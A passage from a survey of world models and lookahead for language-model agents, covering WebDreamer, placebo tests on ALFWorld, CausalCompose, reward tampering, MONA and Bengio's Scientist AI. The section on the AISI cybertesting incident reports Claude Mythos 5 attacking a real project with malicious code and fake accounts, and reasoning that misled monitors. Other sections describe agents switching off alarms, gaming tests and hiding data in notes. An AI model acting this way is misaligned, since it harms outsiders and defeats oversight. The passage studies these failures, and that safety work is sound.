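One remedy is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each prediction. If the penalty is one standard deviation, the agent's chance of choosing one of the five unfamiliar ways falls from 77% to 22%. Alternatively, the agent can leave the familiar way only when another looks at least 3 points better. Both rules lead to the same choices in this example. In general, a penalty adjusts to each candidate's uncertainty but requires an estimate of it, which a fixed margin does not. The agent can also defer to a person, as Madapathi's planner did when it predicted that every candidate would cross the safety limit.

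The penalty also makes the agent reject good options more often. If there is one unfamiliar way and it is really worth 12, the agent wrongly rejects it 63% of the time with the penalty, compared with 25% without it. The penalty is probably still worth using when a mistake would be irreversible, but less so when the agent can undo it in a minute.

A penalty also needs a good estimate of the uncertainty. Disagreement between models can be a misleading estimate, because models trained on the same flawed records can make the same wrong prediction, as they would about restarts if the logs omitted the load.

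### WebDreamer

An agent on a real website can't explore by pressing every button, because it might place an order or change somebody's privacy settings. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces WebDreamer, a system that uses GPT-4o to predict the results of actions instead. GPT-4o proposes several actions, drops the irrelevant ones and briefly describes how each of the others would change the page. It then scores each description 1 if the task would be complete, 0.5 if the agent would be on track and 0 if the action looks wrong, and the scores are averaged over several simulations. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each version completed.

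| Method | VisualWebArena | Online-Mind2Web | Mind2Web-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lookahead | 17.6 | 26.0 | 20.2 |
| Lookahead, GPT-4o predicts | 23.6 | 37.0 | 25.0 |
| Lookahead, Qwen2-VL-7B predicts | 17.2 | 31.0 | 19.2 |
| Lookahead, Qwen2-VL-7B after training on web pages | 21.9 | 35.0 | 24.0 |
| Trying actions out and going back | 26.2 | – | – |

VisualWebArena runs on copies of websites that researchers can reset, so an agent can also try actions for real there and go back. This worked slightly better than WebDreamer but took about four times as long. The other two test sets use live websites, where going back is often impossible. All three test sets are small, and the gain on Mind2Web-Live is five tasks out of 104.

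WebDreamer can also look several steps ahead by imagining the agent's next action on the imagined page and then predicting that action's effect. But Gu and colleagues found that a horizon of one step worked best, and they used it for their main results. Mei and colleagues later found no benefit beyond two or three steps. WebDreamer's gains therefore came from predicting the immediate effect of a click, so they don't show that a language model can foresee a consequence 200 steps away.

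### Replacing the simulation with a placebo

The gains suggest that GPT-4o has a usable model of the web, but they could also come from the extra text that an agent with lookahead reads about each candidate action, which might help even if the predictions are wrong. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) separated the two explanations by keeping a WebDreamer-style agent fixed and changing only the note attached to each candidate, much as a drug trial gives some patients a placebo.

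They used ALFWorld, whose household tasks include putting a clean mug in a coffee machine. From 267 games, they collected 1,590 decisions with four candidate actions each. One of the four was always impossible at that moment, such as taking an object from a shelf the agent had already left. A planning program, given the location of everything, identified which action led to the shortest solution. The language model rated each candidate from 1 to 9 after reading its note, and the agent chose the highest-rated one.

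Without notes, Llama-3.1-8B chose correctly in 67.7% of decisions, and Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B each did so in 85.3%. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of note added.

| Note attached to each candidate | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral text of the same length | −1.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| The purpose of the action, without a prediction | +1.9 | +1.0 | +1.8 |
| The model's own simulation | −1.2 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
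| Its simulations, shuffled among the candidates | −5.2 | −7.1 | −8.2 |
| The true next observation | +11.0 | +8.4 | +8.1 |
| The true observation without newly visible objects | +7.2 | +2.6 | +2.5 |
| The true observation with success and failure swapped | −9.7 | −7.5 | −9.8 |
| True observations, shuffled among the candidates | −11.5 | −10.8 | −11.1 |

Misleading notes made the models perform much worse, so the models were using what they read. True observations helped all three models, but their own simulations made no more difference than neutral filler.

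The main reason is that the model often fails to recognise when an action is impossible. Llama described 86% of the impossible actions as successful. In one game, the agent stood at a bin where it had just seen the CD it needed. It rated taking the CD at 7.34 and going to the bin at 6.82. When it simulated going to the bin, it predicted that it would arrive and find the CD, and the rating for this useless move rose to 7.47, above the rating for taking the CD. When the prediction was replaced with the game's true reply, "Nothing happens", the rating fell to 5.04. This overrating adds to the optimiser's curse because the model's errors do not average zero: it tends to predict the outcome the agent is trying to reach.

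Qwen and Gemma described only about a quarter of the impossible actions as successful. But they correctly predicted failure most often for actions they had already rated lowest without a simulation, so the simulation mainly repeated information already in the ratings.

Information from outside the model did help. Llama gained 5.0 points from simulations written by Qwen, although Llama's simulations lowered the two larger models' scores by about 3 points each. When Chen and Chen corrected only the mistakes about which actions were possible, accuracy rose by 2 to 5 points. True observations helped most, by 18 to 21 points, when the best move was to look somewhere new, because reasoning alone cannot reveal what is in an unopened drawer.

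These results are evidence against asking a model to simulate its own actions. A coding agent that predicts the result of running its own migration script will probably predict success, for the same reason that it proposed the script. A separately trained predictor can supply information that the agent lacks, so the results are not evidence against using one.

### The same notes over whole episodes

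Chen and Chen then let the two larger models play 134 new games from start to finish, with at most 40 steps each. At every step, the agent sampled eight actions and kept up to four different ones as candidates. The table gives the percentage of games solved.

| Method | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| No rating of candidates | 74.6 | 77.6 |
| Rating without notes | 81.3 | 70.9 |
| Note on the action's purpose | 86.6 | 73.9 |
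| Note recalling past observations | 87.3 | 72.4 |
| The model's own simulation | 90.3 | 76.9 |
| Its simulations, shuffled | 76.1 | – |
| The true next observation | 88.8 | 77.6 |

Here simulation helped Qwen solve 12 more games than it did by rating actions without notes, and it did as well as when it saw the true outcome of every candidate action. Yet most of its predictions were false. When it followed a prediction that the object it needed would be in a certain place, the object was there only 32% of the time. That is still twice the rate for first visits without lookahead, so some predictions were sensible guesses about where people keep things.

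The notes that recalled past observations only repeated what the agent had last seen at the place an action would take it to. They made no predictions, yet they still produced two thirds of the gain. Chen and Chen conclude that a simulation works largely as a reminder. The record of a game grows long, and when the model sees only the action "go to shelf 4", it has to search that record for what it found on shelf 4. In one game without notes, Qwen searched the same twelve shelves twice and never found the watch it needed. With simulations, it tried more plausible places and finished in 16 steps. The reminder has to concern the right action, since shuffling the simulations lowered success by 14 points.

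The evidence for this account is weaker for Gemma. Gemma did worse when it rated actions without notes than when it took its first choice, and simulation did little more than make up that loss. The recalled observations gave no clear gain. Each method was also run only once and looked only one step ahead, in a forgiving environment where an impossible action wastes a single step and no action causes harm days later. The experiment shows how notes help an agent find things efficiently, but it does not test whether they help it foresee harm.

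Results from Lu and colleagues fit the idea that lookahead can help for reasons other than good predictions. With a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, their agent solved 65.7% of 134 ALFWorld tasks on the first attempt, compared with 20.1% for ReAct, a standard agent that reasons briefly and then acts. When they limited their agent to one candidate per step, it still solved 60.4%, so comparing candidates accounts for only about 5 points of its 45-point lead over ReAct. The rest may come from the extra reasoning before each action (6.7 seconds per step instead of 0.5) and from notes on earlier tasks, without which the agent solved 56.7%.

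So if an agent succeeds more often after its developers add lookahead, it may still be predicting no better than before. WebDreamer's simulations may also have worked partly as reminders, but Chen and Chen leave tests on websites to future work. The shop could apply their finding simply by putting the table definition, including its constraints, next to every proposed command that touches the table.

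### Agents with a perfect simulator

In these experiments, a program simulated every candidate and showed the model the results. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) instead gave agents a simulator as a tool and let them decide when to use it. They tested nine models that read text and images on four kinds of task: crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole, solving Sokoban puzzles, finding the way through a house, and moving objects with a robot arm. The simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were always right.

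Even so, average success fell for six of the nine models. It rose by one or two percentage points for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini and did not change for the smallest Qwen model. The largest improvement was on the frozen lake, where GPT-5's success rate rose from 77% to 89%.

The smallest Qwen model used the simulator in 7% of episodes and Llama 4 Maverick used it in 99.6%, but Maverick's success rate fell the most, from 35% to 27%. In a separate test with questions about images, the simulator was a video generator. Five of the nine models used it for fewer than 1% of the questions, and accuracy hardly changed.

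Qian and colleagues estimate that agents misused about 15% of the predictions. Some agents went round in loops or kept replanning without making progress. On the image questions, agents often simulated only the answer they already favoured, and an unclear request could produce a plausible picture that confirmed a mistake. Simulating rival answers would have given them a better chance of noticing the mistake. Episodes with more simulations also succeeded less often, but this doesn't show that simulating does harm, since a hard puzzle can lead to both more simulations and more failures.

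Requiring the agents to simulate each action before taking it lowered average success further, to 38% for GPT-5 and 4% for GPT-4o-mini. Part of this drop is probably due to the turn limit. Episodes lasted at most 15 turns, and each simulated step used one. GPT-4o-mini averaged 12 simulations in episodes of about 14 turns, which seems to have left it about two turns for real actions. The limit also disadvantaged agents that chose to simulate, so the study may underestimate how much a simulator helps when simulation doesn't use up turns.

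GPT-5, the most capable model in the study, was one of the two that gained, and newer models may use a simulator better. For now, developers can build the simulation into the program around the agent, as Chen and Chen did with true observations. The agent then sees the predicted result of every candidate action without requesting it, and can use all its turns to act.

### How much a hidden common cause costs

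None of these experiments tested whether a causal model would improve the predictions an agent uses to choose its actions. In *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, Song and Cai (2027) examine this for systems made of several modules, such as a shop's payment and delivery services. They first prove how much worse an ordinary model performs when a hidden factor influences both the recorded actions and the outcome.

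Let $X$ be the outcome, $f$ its true expected value when the agent itself takes an action, and $g$ the best prediction that anyone could learn from the records. When the agent acts, the average squared error of $g$ is

$$E[(X-g)^2] = E[(X-f)^2] + E[(f-g)^2].$$

The first term is noise that no model can remove. The second comes from the hidden factor, and more records don't shrink it because they bring a model closer to $g$, which is the wrong target. In the restart example, $f$ is 22.5% and $g$ is 36.5%.

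An error in one module then spreads to others. If the hidden factor biases the prediction for the payment module by $b$, and each unit of change in that module changes deliveries by $T$, the prediction for deliveries is off by $Tb$. $T$ is the sum of the effects along every route from the payment module to deliveries, so the error can grow, shrink, or cancel out.

A causal model avoids this bias but has errors of its own, because it has to learn each module's mechanism from limited data. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest average squared error of any mechanism, and $T_v$ the total effect of module $v$ on the outcome. If the causal model includes every true link, Song and Cai show that it predicts better whenever

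$$(Tb)^2 > \varepsilon \Big(\sum_v |T_v|\Big)^2.$$

Suppose the payment module has a bias of 2 and a total effect of 1.5 on deliveries, and errors in the delivery module's own mechanism have a weight of 1. The left side is then $3^2 = 9$ and the right side is $2.5^2\,\varepsilon = 6.25\,\varepsilon$. The theorem guarantees that the causal model does better if $\varepsilon$ is 1, but not if it is 2. Without a hidden factor, $b$ is zero and the theorem never gives this guarantee.

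### Learning the links between modules

Song and Cai's system, CausalCompose, looks for links by checking whether a change in one module follows an action in another. In the formal version, the system keeps a link once it has detected a single matching response. If each opportunity reveals a true link with probability of at least $p$, then finding all $E$ true links with probability $1-\delta$ takes at most

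$$N = \frac{\ln(E/\delta)}{p}$$

opportunities per link, rounded up. For ten links, a 95% chance of success and $p = 0.2$, that is 27.

This guarantee covers missed links but not false ones. Suppose two unrelated modules change in matching ways by chance 5% of the time. After 27 opportunities, there is a 75% probability that the rule has linked them, and this probability rises as more evidence is collected. The full system also checks that the direction and delay of a response are consistent, which may remove many false links, but the proof does not cover these checks.

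CausalCompose also treats the agent's recorded actions as interventions, so its links can mislead if a hidden factor influenced those actions.

In simulated linear systems, where the true answer is known, the theory's main predictions held. Without a hidden factor, the average squared error was 0.043 for the ordinary model and 0.040 for a model with the true causal graph. When the hidden factor was strongest, the ordinary model's error rose to 16.3, while the causal model's stayed at 0.040. The gap grew from 1.3 to 4.8 as the horizon lengthened, and fell from 0.25 to 0.13 when the observed actions revealed more about the hidden factor. With more evidence, the accuracy of the learned links rose from 0 to 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

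The results for depth, meaning the number of links in a causal chain, are less clear:

| Depth | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra error of the ordinary model | 3.39 | 3.23 | 3.41 | 4.12 | 3.31 | 4.24 |

Song and Cai see an overall upward trend here, with a rank correlation of 0.54. But the extra error at depth 6 is smaller than at depth 1, and about one in seven random orderings of six numbers would show a trend at least this strong. This is consistent with their theory, in which errors can fade or cancel along a chain.

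### CausalCompose with language-model agents

Song and Cai ran practical tests on ALFWorld and τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a retailer and an airline. The "sequence model" in the table is a language model that predicts from past episodes without a causal graph. The figures are percentages of tasks completed.

| Method | ALFWorld | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world model | 41.79 | 38.10 | 18.19 |
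| Sequence model | 37.31 | 33.33 | 33.33 |
| Model based on correlations | 35.07 | 43.94 | 21.86 |
| True causal graph | 42.54 | 52.38 | 23.81 |
| CausalCompose | 49.55 | 54.86 | 39.05 |

CausalCompose did best in all three environments. In the retail tasks, it needed only one more language model call per task than the sequence model (16.8 versus 15.8). The paper emphasises CausalCompose's lead over the sequence model, which is 12 points in ALFWorld and 22 in retail. However, the agent with no world model also beat the sequence model in both environments, and CausalCompose's lead over that agent is smaller, at 8 and 17 points.

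It is also unclear how much of the lead comes from causal knowledge. An agent given the true causal graph scored 7 points lower in ALFWorld and 15 points lower in the airline tasks than CausalCompose, which had to learn its graph. If better causal knowledge were the main reason for the lead, the agent with the true graph should have done at least as well. Unlike the true graph, CausalCompose also controls the agent. It checks whether an action's prerequisites are in place, sends back actions whose predicted effects conflict, and reports any mismatch between prediction and result. Song and Cai conclude that causal structure helps only when the agent can act on it.

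One of their side experiments shows how much presentation can matter. Highlighting the current goal in the prompt, without changing the graphs, raised success on τ-bench from 45% to 75% for agents with the true graph and from 45% to 60% for agents with a learned one. The 30-point gain is larger than CausalCompose's lead over the sequence model in retail.

Many of the τ-bench scores are multiples of 1/21 (33.33% is 7/21 and 52.38% is 11/21), which suggests that these methods ran on only 21 tasks. The paper does not report the number of retail tasks, the number of runs, confidence intervals for these scores or which language model the agents used. If both methods ran once on 21 tasks, the standard error of the difference between them would be about 15 points, so a 22-point lead could easily be due to chance.

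The ALFWorld evaluation is larger, with 134 tasks. The other methods' scores correspond to whole numbers of tasks, but 49.55% does not. That score is consistent with an average over five runs, in which case the table compares an average with single runs. Even with 134 tasks, the 8-point lead over the agent without a world model is little more than one standard error. Song and Cai advise readers to treat agent results without confidence intervals as diagnostic comparisons, not precise rankings.

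A placebo like Chen and Chen's could show how much the causal graph contributes. Developers would keep CausalCompose's controller and prompts, redraw the graph's arrows at random and run the same tasks again. If the success rate hardly fell, the gains would have come from checking each action before and after taking it, which an agent can do without a causal model.

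## Using predictions to prevent harm

An agent that is excellent at predicting what migrations do could still let the shop's customers pay twice. To prevent this, it must be able to predict the harm, make that prediction while it is working, and change what it does as a result. Each of these conditions can fail while the other two hold.

One agent checks every command for side effects and would abandon any plan that it expected to hurt a customer. But it doesn't know that the billing service repeats requests, so it predicts no harm. Another agent can explain the risk if asked, and would keep the constraint if it thought of the risk, but it is busy getting the tests to pass and doesn't think of it. A third writes in its notes that customers may pay twice and runs the script anyway, because its reward depends only on the tests.

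A better causal model helps only the first agent. The second needs something that makes it predict consequences at the right moment, such as a program that simulates every command. Neither helps the third. Developers can tell these agents apart by asking the agent about the consequence in a separate conversation, reading its reasoning while it works, and telling it the consequence to see whether its behaviour changes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used all three methods after an accident in its own tests.

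### The attack on a software project

In July 2026, AISI gave several models a cybersecurity exercise in which they had to retrieve protected data from a small test network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 instead targeted a real, unrelated software project. According to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, though no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) adds that faulty instructions had ruled out the intended solution, so the model had almost no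 permitted way to succeed.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the worst case from just before the attack. On long tasks, an agent works from a written summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added up to 16 clarifications to this summary, indicating or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise. They then let the model continue while another program simulated replies from the internet. At the same point, they also asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

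With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in every run, including all 25 with 16 clarifications. (They counted preparing an attack as continuing it.) When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in only three of 25 runs. Adding an explicit prohibition prevented far more attacks than listing facts from which the model could work out the harm when asked.

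So Mythos 5 was able to predict the harm, but it is harder to establish whether it did so while acting. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In those runs the models attacked anyway, and the other attacking runs contain no written sign that the models considered the harm. But a model's written reasoning can leave things out, and a direct question may prompt a thought that would not otherwise have occurred. The results also depend on how the question is worded. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said that doing so would harm real people. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their actions.

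Mythos 5 often justified itself by stating that the maintainer was simulated. It treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. In some answers it argued that a responsible exercise would never involve attacking a stranger, so this stranger had to be part of the exercise. That argument assumes that the attack was part of the exercise. All the clearly invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that let the model continue, a pattern they call motivated reasoning. They suspect that training favoured conclusions that help complete tasks, but they had no access to the training process and describe their evidence as indirect.

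In September 2026, Anthropic reported similar behaviour in a separate incident, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. When the model saw signs that the environment was real, it acknowledged possible harm more often but barely changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence became unambiguous. An older model, Claude Opus 4.7, had correctly recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack. But it attacked significantly less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

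Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises that tempted them to attack an outsider:

| Model | Runs that attempted to deliver an attack | Main stated reason for stopping in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
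| Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

The last two models have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because an attack looked difficult, so it might go further where attacking is easier. The low rates of the newer Claude models are also ambiguous, because these models more often suspected that somebody was testing their alignment. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% may not hold on a real network. All of these results come from cybersecurity exercises, where the model's task is to break into something. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

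### Influencing the reward instead of the outcome

An agent that acts on its predictions can still do harm if it has the wrong objective, and better foresight may make the harm worse. Suppose the shop's owner installs an alarm that reports duplicate invoices, and the agent loses 10 points if the alarm goes off. After the migration, this is about 99% likely to happen within ten weeks. The agent also loses 2 points for the effort of recreating the constraint, or 1 for switching off the alarm. An agent that looks only a day ahead does neither, so the alarm eventually goes off and the owner learns of the problem. An agent that foresees the alarm compares an expected loss of 9.9 points with losses of 2 and 1, and switches it off. Customers pay twice in both cases, but the owner isn't alerted when the alarm is off.

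Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse such cases with causal influence diagrams. These are causal graphs with two extra kinds of node: squares for the agent's decisions and diamonds for its rewards. Dotted arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it decides. The shop's diagram contains two routes from the decision to the reward:

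$$\text{action} \to \text{duplicate invoices} \to \text{alarm} \to \text{reward}$$

$$\text{action} \to \text{alarm} \to \text{reward}$$

The owner wants the agent to use the first route, but the second is easier. In general, an agent can have a reason to influence something for the sake of reward only if that thing lies on a directed path from one of its decisions to a reward. A diagram can therefore rule out a motive for tampering, but it can't prove that one exists, because an arrow shows only that an effect is possible.

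Their main example is a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward is

$$R = \theta_d \times \text{diamonds in the area} + \theta_r \times \text{rocks in the area}.$$

The user wants diamonds, so the correct reward values are $\theta_d = 1$ for diamonds and $\theta_r = -1$ for rocks. The agent starts with a faulty reward function that favours rocks. Visiting the user corrects the values, but the agent can also change them by standing on certain tiles. An ordinary reward-maximising agent does best by setting both values to 1 and collecting everything. With one diamond and two rocks in the area, it then receives 3 points at every step, while the correct function would give it −1.

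In one remedy, the agent uses a model of consequences to simulate each plan and scores the predicted states with its current reward function, so changing that function later brings no extra points. But if the agent also foresees that a corrected reward function would change its later behaviour, it has a reason to avoid the user and go on collecting rocks. An agent that plans as if its current goal will never change doesn't avoid the user, and ends up collecting diamonds as intended. Everitt and colleagues prove that this second agent has no reason to influence its reward function, provided the function scores only the state of the environment and doesn't directly affect the environment.

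For the shop, a similar idea would be to score plans by the duplicate invoices the model predicts instead of by the alarm. Switching off the alarm would then not improve a plan's score. But this requires the model to represent duplicate invoices, and a model trained on reward alone may not.

A reward-trained agent can learn to tamper even without an explicit world model, by stumbling on a trick that increases its reward. An agent that models consequences can find such a trick without trying it first, so developers may get no early warning from clumsy attempts.

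### Rejecting or deferring actions

The simplest way to use predictions for safety is to check each action the agent chooses before executing it. The check estimates the chance of harm and, if the estimate is above a threshold, blocks the action or refers it to a person. Madapathi's planner did this in synthetic systems, where the variable that had to stay within limits was already known, but a coding agent's developers first have to decide what counts as harm.

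The threshold is hard to set. If it lets through any command with up to a 1% chance of harm, a plan of 200 such commands can have an 87% chance of causing harm at least once ($1 - 0.99^{200}$), assuming independent risks. A stricter check can produce too many false warnings. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 commands are harmful, and the check catches nine of them and flags 2% of the harmless ones. The owner then receives about 209 warnings, of which 200 are false, and she may soon approve them without reading. Waiting for her approval can also cause harm, for example if a server is about to fail and the delay leads to an outage.

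Anthropic tested several such checks on its 2026 incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behaviour. The cyber classifiers of Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three main incidents, and the classifiers that screen Claude Code's autonomous actions would have blocked two. Monitors that reviewed the models' reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because they classified the environment as simulated, based on that model's reasoning.

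These results support screening for recognisable attacks, but they come from replaying known incidents. They also provide little evidence about delayed accidents. A command that drops a column looks harmless in itself, and a screen would have to predict every step leading to the double charge in order to flag it.

### Short-term optimisation with a far-sighted overseer

Another design takes long-range planning for reward away from the agent and leaves foresight to an overseer. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train an agent to choose the action that maximises

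$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. Rewards from later steps don't count. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on how well they covered the task. Suppose easy and thorough tests both earn 1 point, and the code then earns 1 point with easy tests but only 0.6 with thorough ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning compares totals of 2 and 1.6, so it favours easy tests. With MONA, the code's score doesn't count towards the reward for the tests, but an overseer's approval does. If the overseer gives 0.1 points for easy tests and 0.5 for thorough ones, the totals are 1.1 and 1.5, so MONA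 favours thorough tests.

The real agents behaved much like this invented example. The ordinarily trained agent wrote tests that all had the same correct answer, so they were trivial to pass. It earned high measured reward, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA agent earned less measured reward and wrote better code. MONA also prevented planned cheating in a loan-approval task, where an ordinary agent learned to hide applicants' nationality in its notes, and in a grid where an agent could block a camera. The language-model tasks had only two steps each, and all three environments were built to invite this kind of cheating.

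Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to win approval now, for instance by making a bad action sound sensible. The method also gives up good strategies that the overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues therefore don't recommend it for today's systems and see it as preparation for much more capable ones.

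In the migration example, an overseer who doesn't know about the constraint would approve dropping the column. The double charge eleven days later can't lower that approval, because approval must not depend on what the action caused. When Farquhar and colleagues let it depend on outcomes, multi-step cheating could return. MONA therefore guards against an agent that plans to exploit its reward, but not against an accident that neither the agent nor the overseer foresees. A causal model could help the overseer foresee such accidents.

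### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose separating prediction from action altogether in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would generate theories that explain its data and use them to answer questions with probabilities, without pursuing goals in the world. One use would be as a guardrail for another agent. Given data $\mathcal{D}$ and a proposed action $a$, it would weigh every plausible theory $\tau$:

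$$P(\text{harm} \mid do(a), \mathcal{D}) = \sum_\tau P(\tau \mid \mathcal{D})\,P(\text{harm} \mid do(a), \tau).$$

Suppose the predictor is 80% confident that the billing service never repeats a request. If that is true, the migration has a 0.1% chance of causing a double charge, and if it is false, the chance is 99%. A predictor that uses only its most probable theory reports 0.1%, whereas the weighted average is about 20%, which is high enough to stop the migration until somebody asks the billing team. An earlier paper from Bengio's group, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), studies a stricter rule based on cautious theories that are still plausible. Here that could mean acting on the 99%, which is safer but would also block many harmless actions.

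The average covers only the theories the predictor has thought of, so it stays near zero if none of them includes repeated requests. The optimiser's curse also applies when an agent searches for actions with low predicted harm.

Even an AI that only makes predictions could acquire an incentive to influence events. If training rewards accurate forecasts and people act on them, the AI's influence diagram contains a path from its forecasts through the world to its score. It could then score well by making self-fulfilling forecasts, like the hospital model that withdrew treatment from patients it predicted would die. Its designers have to remove that path, for example by training it only on events that its forecasts could not have affected.

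The 2025 paper sets out a research plan and does not test a working system. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, the same year to develop the idea. Anthropic's analysis offers some indirect evidence for keeping prediction separate from the task. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw single tool outputs from the incident, without the preceding context, were much more likely to recognise a real system than the copy carrying out the attack. All the copies had the same training, so the difference came from the context and not from an absence of goals.

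Because Mythos 5's reasoning misled monitors, a further precaution could be to give the predictor the proposed command and the state of the system but withhold the agent's explanation. The predictor would then need another source, such as the owner's instructions, to determine whether she had authorised a command that would otherwise look destructive.

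## Comparing prediction with reward training

A developer could test whether prediction makes an agent more far-sighted by training one agent with a world model and one without, then comparing how often they succeed. But the agent with the world model usually also gets more computation, longer prompts or a more careful controller, and any of these could explain a higher success rate.

### What a fair comparison needs

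Both agents should start from the same language model and have equal practice in the real environment and equal computing time. Matching both practice and computing time is hard, because a world model uses computing time that the reward-trained agent doesn't need. The developer can run the reward-trained agent twice, once with equal practice and once with equal computing time. The program that manages the model's tools and memory should also be the same for both agents. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, concludes that the effects of the model and of this program are still hard to separate. CausalCompose is an example of this difficulty, because its controller also checked every action.

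A comparison also needs an agent with no predictions and an agent that sees the true outcome of each action. Suppose the first completes 50% of tasks, the second completes 60%, and an agent with a learned model completes 58%. The learned model then provides 80% of the possible benefit, and improving it can add only two percentage points. If seeing the true outcomes didn't help, either the task would not be testing foresight or the agent would be unable to use it. The comparison also needs a placebo, such as shuffled predictions.

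The test should include actions missing from the training data and harm that occurs through intermediate steps. The withdrawn 36-fold improvement came from a test without intermediate steps. A suitable test for the shop would run the migration on a copy of the database, connect a simulated billing service that sometimes repeats requests, and count duplicate invoices over the following weeks.

Prediction and task success need separate scores, because either can improve without the other.

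### Errors that affect decisions

*Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) shows how far the two scores can diverge. In its small grid world, an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal within 60 steps. Twelve numbers describe the state. Six of them matter for the task: the positions of the agent and the key, whether the agent carries the key, and whether the door is open. The other six describe distractions, such as a blinking light and a wandering object.

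They measure decision-relevant error by giving each number $j$ a weight $w_j$, which is zero for the distractions. Over a rollout of $H$ steps, the error is

$$E\left[\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\sum_j w_j\,(\hat s_{t,j}-s_{t,j})^2\right],$$

where $s$ is the true state and $\hat s$ the prediction. Giving all twelve numbers equal weight turns this into the ordinary total error.

Two of their models had almost the same total error (0.151 and 0.152), but a planner succeeded in 97% of episodes with the model whose errors were only about distractions and in 37% with the model whose errors were mostly about relevant numbers. Across 55 models, the rank correlation with success was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for decision-relevant error, where −1 would mean that a larger error always went with less success.

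The experiment's design partly explains this result. In 48 of the models, Wang and colleagues added noise to the true rules, and their planner ignores the distractions, so noise there could not affect it. The other seven models learned from data, and neither measure ranked them reliably. One model trained only on the relevant numbers had the lowest decision-relevant error of the seven but succeeded in just 4% of episodes, because its rollouts drifted into states unlike its training data. Another learned from random behaviour, which rarely included picking up the key. Its average errors were small, but it failed to predict that the agent would be carrying the key afterwards, so the planner never succeeded. Averages hide such rare events, so Wang and colleagues recommend measuring errors on critical events separately.

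The weights also depend on the task. Success with a model that was inaccurate about the colour of a light fell from 97% to 82% when that colour determined which of two cells was the goal and which was a hazard. Somebody must therefore decide which variables count for the shop. If success means only that the tests pass, duplicate invoices get a weight of zero, much as they do in a value-equivalent model.

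### Games and simulated worlds

Video games have the longest record of comparisons. *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model* (Schrittwieser et al., 2020) compares MuZero's scores on 57 Atari games with those of agents that had no world model. A score of 100% matches a human tester's.

| Agent | World model | Frames per game | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | no | 200 million | 231% |
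| LASER | no | 200 million | 431% |
| MuZero Reanalyze | yes | 200 million | 731% |
| R2D2 | no | 37.5 billion | 1,921% |
| MuZero | yes | 20 billion | 2,041% |

At 200 million frames, or about five weeks of continuous play, the world model gives a large advantage. With years of play, R2D2 performs almost as well, although it uses nearly twice as many frames.

DreamerV3 showed a similar advantage in Minecraft, where finding a diamond takes a long series of preparatory tasks. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner et al., 2025) reports that DreamerV3 learned to find diamonds within 100 million steps without human examples, while none of the model-free agents tested found one. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) reports that Dreamer 4 learned without practicing in the game, by training inside a world model built from 2,541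 hours of recorded human play. Dreamer 4 found a diamond in 0.7% of test episodes, and the other agents trained only on recordings never found one.

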